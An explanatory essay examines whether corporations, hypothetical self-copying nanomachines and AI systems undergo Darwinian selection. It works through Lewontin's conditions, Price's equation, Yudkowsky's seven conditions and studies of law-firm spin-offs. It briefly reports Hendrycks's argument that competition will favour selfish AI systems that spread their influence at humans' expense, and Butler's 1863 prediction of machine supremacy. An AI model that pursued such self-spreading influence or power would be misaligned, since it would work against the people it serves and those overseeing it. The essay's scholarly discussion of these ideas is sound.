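# Whether corporations, nanomachines and AI systems undergo Darwinian evolution

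## What it takes for something to evolve

Natural selection changes a population when some members leave more offspring than others and the offspring resemble their parents. Charles Darwin worked it out for plants and animals, but the logic does not depend on biology, and writers have since applied it to languages, religions, firms and machines. The disputed cases here are corporations, hypothetical molecular-scale machines that copy themselves, and AI systems. All compete or would compete, and all have copies or something like copies. If that were enough for natural selection, they should in time acquire features that help them survive and spread, whether or not anyone intended it.

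In January 2004, Perry Metzger argued in a message to the SL4 mailing list, headed *Re: Darwinian dynamics unlikely to apply to superintelligence*, that limited resources and "multiple competing actors capable of passing on characteristics" are enough to create selection pressure. He wrote that getting rid of Darwinian evolution would be like "trying to get rid of gravitation". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, opened his essay *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (17 November 2007) with this claim and asked in reply, "How much selection pressure?" He granted that incompetent corporations go bankrupt, which is a kind of selection, but he thought that neither corporations nor well-designed nanomachines would undergo enough selection to build anything complicated.

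Metzger had already given part of an answer in 2004, when he responded to an earlier list of conditions from Yudkowsky. He wrote that slight advantages produce large changes in the long run by a "compound interest effect", and that breeders have changed wild animals astonishingly within six to twelve generations. Advantages do compound, but only if offspring keep what their parents had, generation after generation, as interest compounds only if the balance carries over each year. Yudkowsky doubted that corporations pass on their traits this reliably, so the analogy does not settle the question for them.

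### The terms, in one example

These terms are easier to apply to molecules in a test tube than to animals. In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the geneticist Richard Lewontin described experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues put a single molecule of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, into a solution of RNA's building blocks and an enzyme that copies RNA. The enzyme copied the molecule, then copied the copies. It occasionally made mistakes, one of which produced an RNA that resisted a chemical that interferes with copying. With the chemical in the solution, the ordinary RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and the resistant RNA every 2.0 minutes. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute.

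Each of these molecules is a replicator, which means that it is copied and that the characteristics of the copies depend on those of the original. Variation means differences between the members of a population in some characteristic, here resistance to the chemical. Heredity is the resemblance of offspring to parents, and its fidelity is how close the resemblance is and how many generations it lasts. A generation is one step from parent to offspring. Fitness is the number of copies or offspring that a member leaves, and relative fitness is that number divided by the population average.

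Spiegelman's figures illustrate how variation, heredity and differences in fitness combine. Over 4.1 minutes, one ordinary molecule becomes two and one resistant molecule becomes about four. In an even mixture the average is about three, so their relative fitnesses are roughly 0.65 and 1.35. If the resistant type began as one molecule in a thousand and nothing else limited growth, it would make up half the population in just under 40 minutes. If the chemical were then removed, the two types would have equal fitness and the resistant type's share would stay constant, even though the variation and heredity had not changed.

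When members of a population do not reproduce in step, the number of offspring they leave is informative only together with the time they took to produce them. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007) imagines two types of cell that always split into two daughters, with one type dividing sooner than the other. Measured per lifetime, the two types are equally fit because every cell leaves two offspring, but the faster type still takes over.

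### Lewontin's conditions

Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions:

1. The members of a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
2. The different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Parents and offspring are correlated in how much each contributes to future generations.

While these hold, he wrote, the population will evolve. He specified no mechanism of inheritance, so inheritance could be cultural as well as genetic. He deliberately left out scarcity, because two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster than the other. Selection therefore does not require limited resources, which make up half of Metzger's formula, but they do change its character. Godfrey-Smith's textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* gives the example of rabbits in colonial Australia, where for a while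 the less fit multiplied along with the fittest. One type must shrink for another to grow only when food or space runs out.

In the 1980s, Lewontin amended the condition about heredity so that the characteristic has to be partly heritable, but fitness need not be. Godfrey-Smith uses a simple case to show why this is an improvement. If tall parents have more children and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller, even if height no longer affects how many children that generation has.

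The conditions are easy to meet, so meeting them implies little. Offspring need only resemble their parents more than they resemble a random member of the parents' generation. A population can also meet the conditions without changing, as Godfrey-Smith shows with a small example adapted from the philosopher Robert Brandon. In a population of two large and two small individuals, the large ones leave three offspring between them and the small ones leave one. Fitness clearly differs, and offspring mostly take after their parents. But one of the large individuals' offspring is small, so the new generation again has two large members and two small ones. Selection favored large individuals, but a bias in inheritance cancelled its effect. Steven Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. III*, builds on the biologist George Williams's general form of this comparison between selection and inheritance,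 in which hereditary information counts as a unit of evolution only where selection outweighs the decay that imperfect transmission causes.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich therefore treat Lewontin's conditions as minimal criteria, which populations can satisfy to very different degrees. They borrow from Godfrey-Smith a scale that runs from paradigm cases of Darwinian evolution to marginal ones. A paradigm case has plenty of variation, faithful but imperfect copying, and a setting in which small changes tend to have small effects. Empires are marginal because they grow at different rates according to their strengths but do not clearly reproduce. Most computer viruses are also marginal because they multiply without mutating. Corporations and AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions and still fall anywhere on this scale.

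### Three claims that travel together

People who say that corporations or machines "evolve" may be making any of three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that the population changes by selection, that selection is strong enough to build complex adaptations, or that the adaptations will be selfish.

Selection can change a population even without reproduction. In the simplest case Godfrey-Smith considers, a disease kills more members of type B than of type A, so type A's share of the population rises. He is inclined to call this a fragment of evolution by natural selection and to keep the full name for processes that include reproduction. One-step selection is a single round in which some existing variants survive or spread and others do not, with nothing new built up. The economist Geoffrey Hodgson points out in *The Nature and Units of Social Selection* that when such selection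 works by elimination, it can transform a social population very fast. Elimination also uses up the differences it acts on, so it eventually stops.

An adaptation is a feature that a population has because it helped earlier members to survive or reproduce. A complex adaptation, such as an eye, has many parts that are useless without each other. It requires cumulative selection, which is selection repeated over many generations so that later changes build on earlier ones. Godfrey-Smith explains why the repetition matters with an example, given here with illustrative figures. Suppose that the last mutation needed for an eye occurs once in a million births and helps only an animal that already has all the other necessary genes. If ten animals in each generation are born with those genes, the eye will take about 100,000 generations to appear. If the genes were useful for some other reason, and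 selection has spread the full set to a million births per generation, the wait is about one generation. Selection therefore makes the eye more likely to appear by increasing the number of animals in which the last mutation would work. Empedocles and Lucretius missed this. Both imagined a burst of variation at the beginning of the world followed by a culling of monsters, but the survivors never went through a second round of variation and selection.

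In his essay, Yudkowsky lists seven properties that a population needs to evolve complex adaptations. These requirements are much stricter than Lewontin's conditions.

Whether the adaptations are selfish is a separate question. Metzger expected nature "bloody in tooth and claw" to continue at a higher level, and the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition will favour selfish AI systems, meaning those with traits that spread their influence at the expense of humans. Strong selection does not always produce such traits. Boudry and Friederich give the counterexample of domestication, in which intense selection by breeders made animals docile and obedient. Metzger's own evidence for rapid change was a set of Russian experiments on domesticating wild animals. They support his view that a few generations can change a lot, but they fit poorly with the expectation that the result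 will be vicious.

In the oldest well-known version of the idea, machines gain power without being selfish. Samuel Butler's letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius", appeared in The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, on 13 June 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*. Butler traced the watch back to the clumsy clocks of the thirteenth century, and all machinery back to the lever, and predicted that machines would one day hold "the real supremacy over the world and its inhabitants". He thought "subservience to the use of man" played the part of natural selection, because people make more of the machines that serve them best. Humans would control how machines reproduced, at least until machines developed reproductive organs of a kind he could hardly imagine. He described these future rulers as free of jealousy, ambition and greed, and expected them to treat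 humans about as kindly as humans treat horses and dogs. The letter is at least half a joke, and it ends with a call to destroy every machine, but Butler saw that machines might succeed by pleasing their makers and could still gain supremacy that way.

### What copying means in each case

A corporation has no mechanism for copying itself as a whole. It can spin off a division as an independent company, which Yudkowsky treats as its child. The child may start with some of the parent's staff and habits. But he argued that much of a corporation's character comes from a few senior officers, such as the chief executive, who cannot be duplicated for the new company. Corporations also acquire characteristics from firms other than their parents, for instance by imitating a rival's methods, which is called horizontal transmission. Boudry and Friederich note that it tangles the lines of descent, and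 the more of it there is, the less one can learn about a firm from its ancestry.

A self-copying nanomachine is a hypothetical device that would build another device like itself, atom by atom, from stored instructions, and give it a copy of those instructions. The instructions would be digital, like a DNA sequence. Yudkowsky expected that advanced nanomachines could copy themselves faithfully through thousands of generations. Their heredity would therefore be excellent, unlike that of corporations, but a population of exact copies has no differences for selection to act on.

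An AI model like those behind today's chatbots is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. During training, a program repeatedly runs the model on an enormous number of examples, measures how far its output is from the desired output, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. After training, the weights stay fixed and determine how the model responds to input. Copying the file produces an exact copy of the model and costs very little compared with training. The same weights can run on thousands of machines at once.

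Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model. A developer copies the finished weights and trains the copy on a smaller set of examples, such as medical questions with good answers. The modified copy keeps most of the original's abilities, and another developer can fine-tune it in turn. Models can therefore form lineages, or lines of descent from a common ancestor. A company can also train a new model from scratch, reusing an older model's design, data or methods but not its weights. It is much less clear whether the new model counts as offspring of the older one.

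Yudkowsky's 2007 essay does not discuss AI systems, so applying its conditions to them extends his argument, even though his exchange with Metzger three years earlier took place in a thread about superintelligence. One difficulty is that AI models are both copied faithfully and redesigned deliberately. Boudry and Friederich ask whether file-copying errors or designers' deliberate changes would count as mutations in AI models, and whether those changes would be small or wholesale. They observe that Hendrycks gives no clear answer.

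## Price's equation and the seven conditions for strong selection

Yudkowsky objected to Metzger that selection varies in strength, and he used Price's equation to measure it. George Price published the first version in 1970. *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* gives only its simplest form, in which the change in the average value of a characteristic equals the covariance between that characteristic and relative fitness. Yudkowsky adds that the equation needs a correction when inheritance is not straightforward, for instance when better nutrition makes a generation taller than its parents. When traits are copied inaccurately, the correction can be larger than the effect of selection.

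### The equation in full

Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes the complete equation as

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

- z is the characteristic, expressed as a number for each parent. It can be a height in centimetres, or simply 1 for members that have a gene and 0 for members that lack it. The bar means an average, so Δz̄ is the difference between the offspring's average and the parents' average.
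- w is relative fitness, which averages 1 across the population.
- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of the two: the average of w times z, minus the average of w times the average of z. It is positive when members with more of the characteristic leave more offspring.
- Δz, without the bar, is how far one parent's offspring differ on average from that parent.
- E is an average over all the parents. E(wΔz) therefore counts each parent's Δz in proportion to the offspring it leaves.

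Gardner calls the covariance the selection term and the rest the transmission term. The name "transmission term" is a little narrow, because the term includes every cause of change other than selection, such as new food sources and lightning strikes, as Frank (2012) stresses in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*.

The offspring of a given parent average z + Δz, and they count w times as heavily in the new population as the parent did in the old one. The new average is therefore E(wz) + E(wΔz). Because w averages 1, the old average, E(z), equals E(w)E(z). Subtracting it from the new average leaves the covariance, Cov(w, z), plus the transmission term, E(wΔz). This derivation assumes nothing about genes, so the equation applies to any two groups whose members an observer can link as parents and offspring.

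Because w measures relative fitness, a characteristic does not become more common by helping everyone equally. Yudkowsky imagines a "Frodo gene" whose carrier saves the whole species from extinction. Members without the gene benefit as much as members with it, so the gene's share of the population does not rise.

### One generation, with good and bad copying

Suppose that half of a population has a trait that increases offspring by 3%. Members without it leave one offspring each on average and members with it leave 1.03, so the overall average is 1.015. Dividing by that average gives relative fitnesses (w) of 0.9852 and 1.0148. The trait value (z) is 1 for members with the trait and 0 for the rest. The average of w times z is half of 1.0148, or 0.5074, and the average of w times the average of z is 0.5. The covariance is the difference, 0.0074, so with perfect inheritance the trait's share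 rises from 50% to about 50.7% in one generation.

Now suppose that 2% of the offspring of parents with the trait fail to inherit it. For those parents Δz is −0.02, and the transmission term is 0.5 × 1.0148 × (−0.02), or about −0.0101. Selection is as strong as before, but the trait's share falls to 49.7%.

With losses of 1% instead of 2%, the share still rises, to 50.2%, and keeps rising until about 66% of the population has the trait. As the trait becomes common, fewer members lack it, so the covariance shrinks while the losses grow, until the two cancel. Frank describes this kind of standstill as a balance between selective improvement and decay in transmission. If the losses exceed about 2.9%, the trait eventually disappears.

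Copying errors can also go in both directions. If a tenth of all offspring switch type at random, each round of copying moves the trait's share a fifth of the way back to 50%. The share therefore climbs only to about 53% and stays there, however long selection continues.

In genetics the transmission term is usually near zero, because cells copy DNA without regard to what it encodes and mutations are random with respect to usefulness. Nettle (2020) argues in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* that we cannot assume the same of culture. He simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, each of whom learned from five singers of the previous generation. In one version, singers with intricate and unpredictable songs attracted the most pupils, but the pupils forgot some of the surprising turns and substituted more obvious ones. Songs became steadily simpler, even though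 selection favoured intricate ones throughout. When pupils instead chose their teachers at random and forgot in the same way, the trend looked almost identical. A trend in a population of firms or songs is therefore poor evidence that selection produced it.

### Why covariance and not correlation

Correlation measures how well one quantity predicts another, on a scale from −1 to 1. Covariance also depends on how widely the two quantities vary. Yudkowsky uses this difference to argue that precisely made machines would barely evolve, giving the example of a quantity that ranges only from 50.0001 to 50.0009.

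Suppose half of a population has a characteristic value of 50.0001 and the other half 50.0009, and the higher value always goes with more offspring. The correlation between the characteristic and offspring number is perfect, but even if the lower half left no offspring, the average would rise only from 50.0005 to 50.0009. If the upper half left 3% more offspring than the lower half, the average would rise by 0.000006. A narrow range of offspring numbers also keeps the change small. If the characteristic is 0 or 9, and the two kinds leave 50.0001 and 50.0009 offspring respectively, the average rises only from 4.5 to 4.500036.

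Yudkowsky mistakenly writes that correlation is covariance divided by variance. That quotient is the slope of a regression line, whereas correlation is covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. His conclusion is still right. As Gardner explains, Price showed that the selection term equals the slope of the best straight line relating fitness to the characteristic, multiplied by the variance of the characteristic. If the variance is tiny, the selection term can be large only if the slope is enormous.

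The decimals themselves are weak evidence, because changing the units would turn 0.0008 metres into 800,000 nanometres. The argument works for characteristics whose entire range makes little practical difference.

### How long an advantage takes to spread

The trait in the example started at 50%, where selection changes its share almost as fast as it can. A new mutation starts as a single copy, so in a population of 100,000, a 3% advantage raises its expected share by only about 0.3 in a million per generation.

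Yudkowsky uses two figures from population genetics that he had explained two weeks earlier in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*. A new mutation that increases offspring by 3% has about a 6% chance of spreading to the whole population. If it does, the spread takes about 768 generations in a population of 100,000.

The 6% comes from a rule that the biologist J. B. S. Haldane published in 1927. Under this rule, the line's chance of survival is roughly 2s, where s is the advantage, here 0.03. The chance is low because the line starts with one individual. If its number of offspring varies randomly around an average of 1.03, following a Poisson distribution, it has a 36% chance of leaving none, and its first few descendants run similar risks. The line dies out only if every offspring's line dies out, so its chance of survival, P, satisfies 1 − P = e^(−(1+s)P). For small s the positive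 solution is close to 2s, and for s = 0.03 it is 5.8%.

This rule assumes that the variance in offspring numbers is about 1, as in the standard model. *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* gives a more general version, which divides 2s by that variance. If a few members left most of the offspring and the variance were 10, the chance would drop to 0.6%. The rule also fails for large advantages, since 2s would eventually exceed 100%. In simulations from *Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations*, with 200,000 runs for each value of s, the chance matched Haldane's rule closely when s was small and fell below it as s grew.

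Once the mutation is common, luck hardly matters, and compound growth determines how long the mutation takes to spread. The ratio of members with the mutation to those without it grows by a factor of 1.03 each generation. It begins at about 1 to 100,000 and has to reach about 100,000 to 1. That takes roughly 2 ln(N)/s generations, where N is the population size and ln is the natural logarithm. Yudkowsky's numbers give 2 × 11.51 / 0.03, or 768, so his figure is correct. The mutation takes half of that time, about 384 generations, to spread from one copy to half the population.

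The number of generations depends much more on the size of the advantage than on the size of the population. Making the population five times larger raises it only from 768 to 875, whereas increasing the advantage from 3% to 50% cuts it to about 57. Competing firms may well differ by more than 3% in how fast they grow or multiply, so the 768 generations in this genetics example are not a minimum for everything that evolves.

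These waiting times add up when one change depends on another. Yudkowsky considers a mutation B that gives a 5% advantage, but only to members that have mutation A. While 1% of the population has A, the average advantage of B is 0.05%, and its chance of spreading is 0.1%. B therefore mostly has to wait for A to become common, and a third change that relies on both has to wait for B. He estimates that each step takes about a thousand generations. In the comments, he concedes that the steps can overlap, because B already has a substantial advantage once half the population has A.

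### The seven conditions

Yudkowsky writes that a population that meets all seven of his conditions will undergo enough cumulative selection to produce complex adaptations.

1. The entities replicate. Otherwise selection can only remove some of what already exists.
2. Their characteristics vary substantially. In a population of exact copies the covariance is zero, however fierce the competition. This is the purpose of proposals to encrypt a nanomachine's instructions so that any copying error ruins them.
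3. Their reproduction varies substantially. If all members leave nearly the same number of offspring, no characteristic can gain much on another.
4. The characteristics stay correlated with reproduction. A thick coat that helps in cold generations and does equal harm in warm ones will make no headway if the two alternate. A trait worth 3% in only one generation out of ten has an average advantage of 0.3%, so it needs about 7,700 generations to spread and has a 0.6% chance of doing so.
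5. Offspring inherit the characteristics with high fidelity over many generations. DNA achieves this with about one error per hundred million bases (the letters of its code) in each generation.
6. Newborn members frequently make up a significant fraction of the breeding population. If newcomers replace only a hundredth of the population each year, one generation's worth of change takes about a century.
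7. All of this remains true through many generations. A single generation of selection at 3% moved the share in the example by less than one percentage point.

Selection requires much less than the seven conditions for strong selection. Lewontin's conditions set no minimum for variation or fidelity, and a single round of elimination needs no inheritance. High fidelity, frequent births and many repetitions are essential only for complex adaptations, but a single round can have serious consequences if a dangerous variant already exists.

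Complex adaptations require accurate copying because they have more parts that offspring can fail to inherit. A rare trait can spread as long as its carriers' extra offspring outnumber the offspring that fail to inherit it. If carriers leave 50% more offspring than others, the trait can survive even when almost a third of their offspring lack it. A simple, very useful trait can therefore spread in a population with poor heredity. But if an adaptation has a hundred parts, all of them necessary, and offspring fail to inherit each part 1% of the time, only 37% of offspring receive the complete set. Carriers would then have to leave 2.7 times as many offspring as others to keep the adaptation from dying out. If each part were a stretch of a thousand DNA bases, the chance of any error in the set would be about 0.1%, and a very small advantage would be enough.

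Fidelity can also decide which variant wins. According to Caltech, researchers tested this with digital organisms, which are computer programs that copy themselves and mutate. They matched 12 programs against rivals that suffered less from mutations. The 12 programs copied themselves about 1.5 times as fast as their rivals, but the slower program won in every pair once the mutation rate was high enough.

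The list omits continuing sources of new variation, which a summary quoted in *[SEQ RERUN] No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* adds. Once every member of a population has a trait, its covariance with fitness is zero and selection can't change it further. Copying therefore has to be accurate but not perfect. At DNA's error rate, any particular one-letter mutation appears about once in a hundred generations in a population of a million, which provides enough variation for evolution to continue.

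New variation also has to be useful. A commenter on *Evolutions Are Stupid* recalled a fellow student who ran a genetic algorithm, a program that repeatedly copies candidate designs with random changes and keeps the best, on a reprogrammable chip. Once he had it running, he needed half a semester to get the chip to pass seven bits from seven inputs to seven outputs in the right order. This is only an anecdote, but progress was slow even though such an algorithm has copying, variation, selection and repetition built in. Another commenter pointed out that better designs should also usually lie close to designs that are already good.

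The argument also has a logical gap. Yudkowsky claims only that the seven conditions together are sufficient for complex adaptations to evolve. His conclusion that corporations and nanomachines will not evolve them requires the converse, that a population which badly fails one of the conditions cannot. The calculations about inheritance and waiting times support the converse in the cases they cover, but they show differences of degree rather than fixed thresholds. For instance, poor heredity is less of an obstacle when advantages are large. The essay also does not say how much variation counts as "substantial".

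### Stars, and selection without copying

Yudkowsky compares corporations to stars to show what happens without copying. A star that explodes soon after it forms is less likely to be seen, so the visible stars are disproportionately long-lived. Bankruptcy likewise makes the surviving firms more competent on average than all the firms ever founded. But a long-lived star does not pass on its longevity to new stars, so he expects that astronomers will never find intricate mechanisms that seem designed to keep stars burning.

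A commenter objected that later stars do differ from earlier ones, because they contain heavier elements that earlier stars made. The population of stars does change in this way, but not because the longest-burning stars leave more descendants like themselves.

Charlat, Ariew and colleagues (2021) quantify the difference in *Natural Selection beyond Life?* In their model, a green entity has an 80% chance of lasting through each time step and a blue one has a 40% chance. In one version, each lost entity is equally likely to be replaced by a green or a blue one, as if a factory made the replacements. Green comes to dominate, but blue never disappears. The paper reports that blue settles at a fifth of the population, although the stated rates give a quarter. In the other version, each replacement is a copy of an entity chosen at random. Blue then vanishes from a population of 1,000, and by the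 same rates it should fall below one in a thousand after about 15 steps.

Papale, Kulish and colleagues (2026), in *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction*, model selection among units that do not reproduce. The environment produces two types of unit and periodically destroys them all. While they last, the units alter their surroundings in ways that make the environment more likely to produce their own type again, and the type that does this more effectively can win. The model has no mutation, so it selects between the two original types and never produces a third. Papale and colleagues accept that a population must regenerate if selection is to explain where new traits come from.

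Bourrat (2013), in *From survivors to replicators*, reports simple models in which selection acts on entities that neither reproduce nor inherit anything, and in which reproduction and heredity evolve once mutations supply new variation. If this holds outside simple models, selection can produce at least one complicated ability, copying, in entities that do not yet have it.

The star analogy is weakest for things that change while they last. *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere* discusses the biologist Ford Doolittle's proposal, in which potentially immortal entities never reproduce but occasionally acquire changes that help them survive. Survivors can accumulate several such changes and so improve somewhat. Godfrey-Smith calls selection without reproduction "a pale analogue of the Darwinian process". Without copying, an early change stays in one entity, so the next change has far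 fewer chances to build on it than in his example of the eye. A long-lived firm that keeps revising its methods is more like Doolittle's entities than like a star, although Yudkowsky would credit most of the revisions to the intelligence of the people who make them.

### What the equation cannot settle

Price's equation is true by definition, which critics see as a flaw. According to Gardner, the economist Matthijs van Veelen and his colleagues compared it to a footballer saying that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that this is what a child learning the game needs to know. In his view, the equation defines selection and does not predict what selection will do. Frank, who had called it a mathematical tautology, adds that its general form contains too little information to follow a population through several generations. The covariance for each generation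 has to come from new data or further assumptions.

Charlat and colleagues also point out that the covariance is positive in any collection of things where some property goes with durability. Anyone who treats a positive covariance as proof of natural selection will therefore find it nearly everywhere, among stars as well as rabbits.

The equation refutes Metzger's formula if the formula is read as a guarantee, because the covariance can be zero even when resources are limited and competitors pass on their characteristics. But Yudkowsky overstates his case when he writes that the equation "only operates to the extent that characteristics are heritable". That is true of the short version in his essay, but the full version includes a transmission term that accounts for failures of inheritance, so it holds however bad the inheritance is.

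The rest of his argument depends on premises about the world. For corporations, the main premise is that spin-offs resemble their parents too loosely for the effects of selection to accumulate. For nanomachines, he assumes that engineers will keep heritable variation close to zero and that the machines will run out of raw material after a few generations. Any of these premises could be false, and the equation would still hold.

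## Inheritance between corporations

In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, Yudkowsky bases his argument about corporations on weak inheritance from parent to spin-off. If a corporation's great-great-grandchildren do not much resemble it, the traits that selection favoured in its generation have been lost by then, and the gains cannot accumulate.

He attributes the intricate features of corporations to human intelligence. Someone designs a new way to run a factory, and this complete "mutation" might take a thousand bits to specify. Each bit halves the set of possibilities, so even a hundred-bit feature is one choice among about 10^30. Bankruptcy then removes some of the designs, but he thinks this adds only a handful of bits.

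Failure rates support his estimate. Phillips (2002), in *A Genealogical Approach to Organizational Life Chances*, followed Silicon Valley law firms from 1946 to 1996, and about 8% of them failed each year. At that rate 1.5% of firms would last fifty years, so surviving that long narrows the possibilities by about six bits. This is an upper limit, because some firms survive by luck. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, borrows an illustration from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair plays until the winner of the first toss has lost the lead. After ten years about a hundred pairs are still playing. If their heirs continue the games, a dozen or so pairs are still playing after a thousand years. A century-old company could also have survived by this kind of luck.

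Six bits per generation would be plenty if they accumulated, since fifty generations would yield three hundred bits. The argument therefore depends on how much of each generation's gain the next one keeps.

### How quickly a resemblance fades

Suppose that a spin-off keeps half of whatever distinguished its parent from an ordinary firm. The spin-off's own child keeps a quarter, and after four generations about 6% is left. If selection adds one unit of difference in each generation and half of the total is lost at the next spin-off, the total after each round of selection goes from 1 to 1.5 to 1.75 and never exceeds 2, or twice the effect of a single round, however many generations pass.

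| Share of a difference that offspring keep | Left after four generations | Most that selection can build up, in single-generation gains |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 2 |
| 75% | 32% | 4 |
| 90% | 66% | 10 |
| 99% | 96% | 100 |

At the ceiling, the two terms of Price's equation cancel, as in the earlier examples. DNA has a far higher ceiling. At the error rate Yudkowsky cites, a single base has a 50% chance of remaining unchanged after about 69 million generations.

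The table assumes that whatever offspring fail to inherit falls back to the fixed level of an ordinary firm. In a real industry, that level can change. If good methods spread by imitation, a new firm that loses its parent's methods may copy equally good ones from its rivals. How much this weakens the argument depends on how well firms copy each other, which economists began studying long before 2007.

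### Imitation, routines and inertia

Alchian wanted to show that economists could predict how an industry would change without assuming that managers know how to maximise profits. Firms that make a profit survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever their reasons for acting as they did. Suppose that wages rise and every employer says in a survey that he will not adjust his workforce. Firms that already used less labour per unit of capital now have lower costs than their competitors and survive more often. The average firm therefore uses less labour, although no firm has changed. This one-step selection requires each firm to stay roughly as it was, but it doesn't require inheritance between firms.

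For longer processes, Alchian used imitation as the counterpart to heredity. Because managers cannot work out the best course, they copy what successful firms seem to have in common, such as a customary markup or an advertising policy. They copy imperfectly, and some of their mistakes turn out to be improvements that others then copy. In his account, firms can pass on their methods without producing spin-offs, so weak resemblance between a company and its spin-offs does not refute him.

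The economist Edith Penrose attacked Alchian's comparison in the *American Economic Review* in 1952. According to Levallois, in *Why were biological analogies in economics "a bad thing"?*, she objected that such analogies leave out people's intentions. Firms grow because business people seek profits, and a theory that ignores this motive omits the main cause of their growth. She also thought the comparison gave the growth of firms an "aura of 'naturalness'" and diverted attention from ethics and public policy. In a footnote she quoted John D. Rockefeller, who likened the growth of a large business to the American Beauty rose, whose splendour requires the sacrifice of the early buds around it. He called this "a law of nature and a law of God", although it is a gardener who removes the buds.

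Penrose's objection about motives does not refute Alchian's basic claim, because he accepted that people act with purposes and argued that losses eliminate firms regardless. Her objection is stronger against his account of where new methods come from, because people usually invent them deliberately. Yudkowsky makes the same observation and therefore expects little from selection among firms, while Penrose concluded from it that the analogy should be dropped. Levallois reports that, much later, Penrose told Geoffrey Hodgson she had revised her opinion.

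Sidney Winter pointed out that Alchian had not explained how successful behaviour persists, even within one firm. Imitation does not fully explain its spread between firms either, because if a firm succeeds without knowing why, its imitators cannot know what to copy. In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, Winter and Nelson (1982) built their theory on routines, an organisation's regular ways of doing things, such as setting prices or training new staff. Routines contain what an organisation knows and can do, and they can outlast the people who follow them because newcomers learn them from colleagues. In models of this kind, firms with more efficient routines earn higher profits, invest more and grow. A good routine can therefore account for a larger share of an industry's output as a single company expands, without any spin-off.

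Selection can act on firms' routines only if the routines last long enough for markets to reward or punish them. The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman called this stability structural inertia and gave a reason to expect it. Changing an organisation's core routines raises its risk of failure, at least for a while, because staff have to relearn their work and relations with customers may suffer. *Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006) applies this idea to young technology companies in Silicon Valley. It argues that altering the founders' model of employment destabilises a company more than replacing its founding chief executive with an outsider. If so, much of a young company's character lies in arrangements that its members could reproduce elsewhere, and it matters less that a chief executive cannot be copied.

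Hodgson and the management theorist Thorbjørn Knudsen go furthest in defending the evolutionary approach. They argue that the principles of variation, inheritance and selection apply to firms as well as organisms, even though the mechanisms differ, a position known as generalised Darwinism. In a 2007 exchange that Levallois describes, Richard Nelson, a founder of evolutionary economics, replied that economists should start from what they observe in economies and build their theories around it. Hodgson and Knudsen thought it sounder to derive testable hypotheses from a general theory. Nelson's advice is hard to avoid in the dispute about corporations, because the general principles don't specify how faithfully firms inherit anything, and researchers can only measure that by observation.

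### What spin-offs take from their parents

Law firms are a good place to look for inheritance because their main assets are their lawyers' skills and contacts, and those lawyers can leave to start a rival firm. Phillips used annual legal directories to trace 513 Silicon Valley partnerships over fifty years. He counted a firm as an offspring if at least one founder had worked at another Silicon Valley firm within the previous three years. By this definition, 137 of the firms, or 27%, had a parent.

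He expected new firms to resemble the old firm more when their founders had held higher positions there. The most senior lawyers were name partners, whose names appear in the firm's title. Below them were regular partners, then associates, who are salaried lawyers working under the partners. Firms founded by former name partners resembled their parent firms more than other offspring did, both in the number of associates per partner and in how many of the parent's areas of law they practised. Firms founded by regular partners and those founded by associates did not differ reliably from each other in these respects.

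These comparisons are good evidence that inheritance occurs and that it depends on who leaves. They do not measure its fidelity, because a reliable difference between ranks could occur whether the overall resemblance is strong or weak. The study covers only one step from parent to child, so it does not show whether grandchildren still resembled their grandparents. The results therefore cannot establish which row of the table above law firms belong in.

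Parents' success or failure also predicted that of their offspring. Offspring whose parent had failed within the three years before their founding later failed at about 2.3 times the rate of other offspring, or about twice the rate after Phillips adjusted for the parent's size and age and for firms with several parents. This comes close to meeting Lewontin's original third condition, a correlation between parents and offspring in how well they do.

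Phillips attributes the pattern to poor routines and a shortage of resources that the offspring inherited. If the break-up itself had damaged both firms, the harm should have been greatest while the offspring were young, but it was not. Firms with a higher predicted risk of failure were also not reliably more likely to produce offspring, which counts against the explanation that people found new firms mainly because their old ones are failing.

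Founders also seem to bring habits from their old firms whether or not those habits help. Coming from a large firm improved the survival of offspring founded by lower-ranking lawyers, but not of those founded by name partners. Phillips attributes this to senior people from large firms bringing routines that suit a large bureaucracy but burden a small start-up. If founders took only useful habits, the resemblance between firms would look more like intelligent choice than inheritance. Copying harmful habits along with useful ones is closer to genetic inheritance.

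In other ways these firms reproduce quite unlike organisms. In the year a member left to found a new firm, the parent's risk of failure rose about fourfold, and it declined only slowly afterwards. Both firms can use the same routine, but the old firm loses any client who follows a departing partner. Phillips had no reliable data on clients and could not fully separate their effect from that of routines. Some of the apparent inheritance of success may therefore be a transfer of clients. For six years the offspring failed at a rate about 38% lower than that of firms whose founders had no recent experience in the valley, but after that the difference was no longer reliable.

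The most serious obstacle to accumulation may be that 73% of firms had no recorded parent. If the 27% with parents kept half of what distinguished those parents and the rest inherited nothing, new firms as a group would keep only about 13%. This figure is too low, because some founders surely brought routines from law firms in other regions, and some new firms were branch offices of firms elsewhere. But those routines did not come from the Silicon Valley firms that local competition had already tested.

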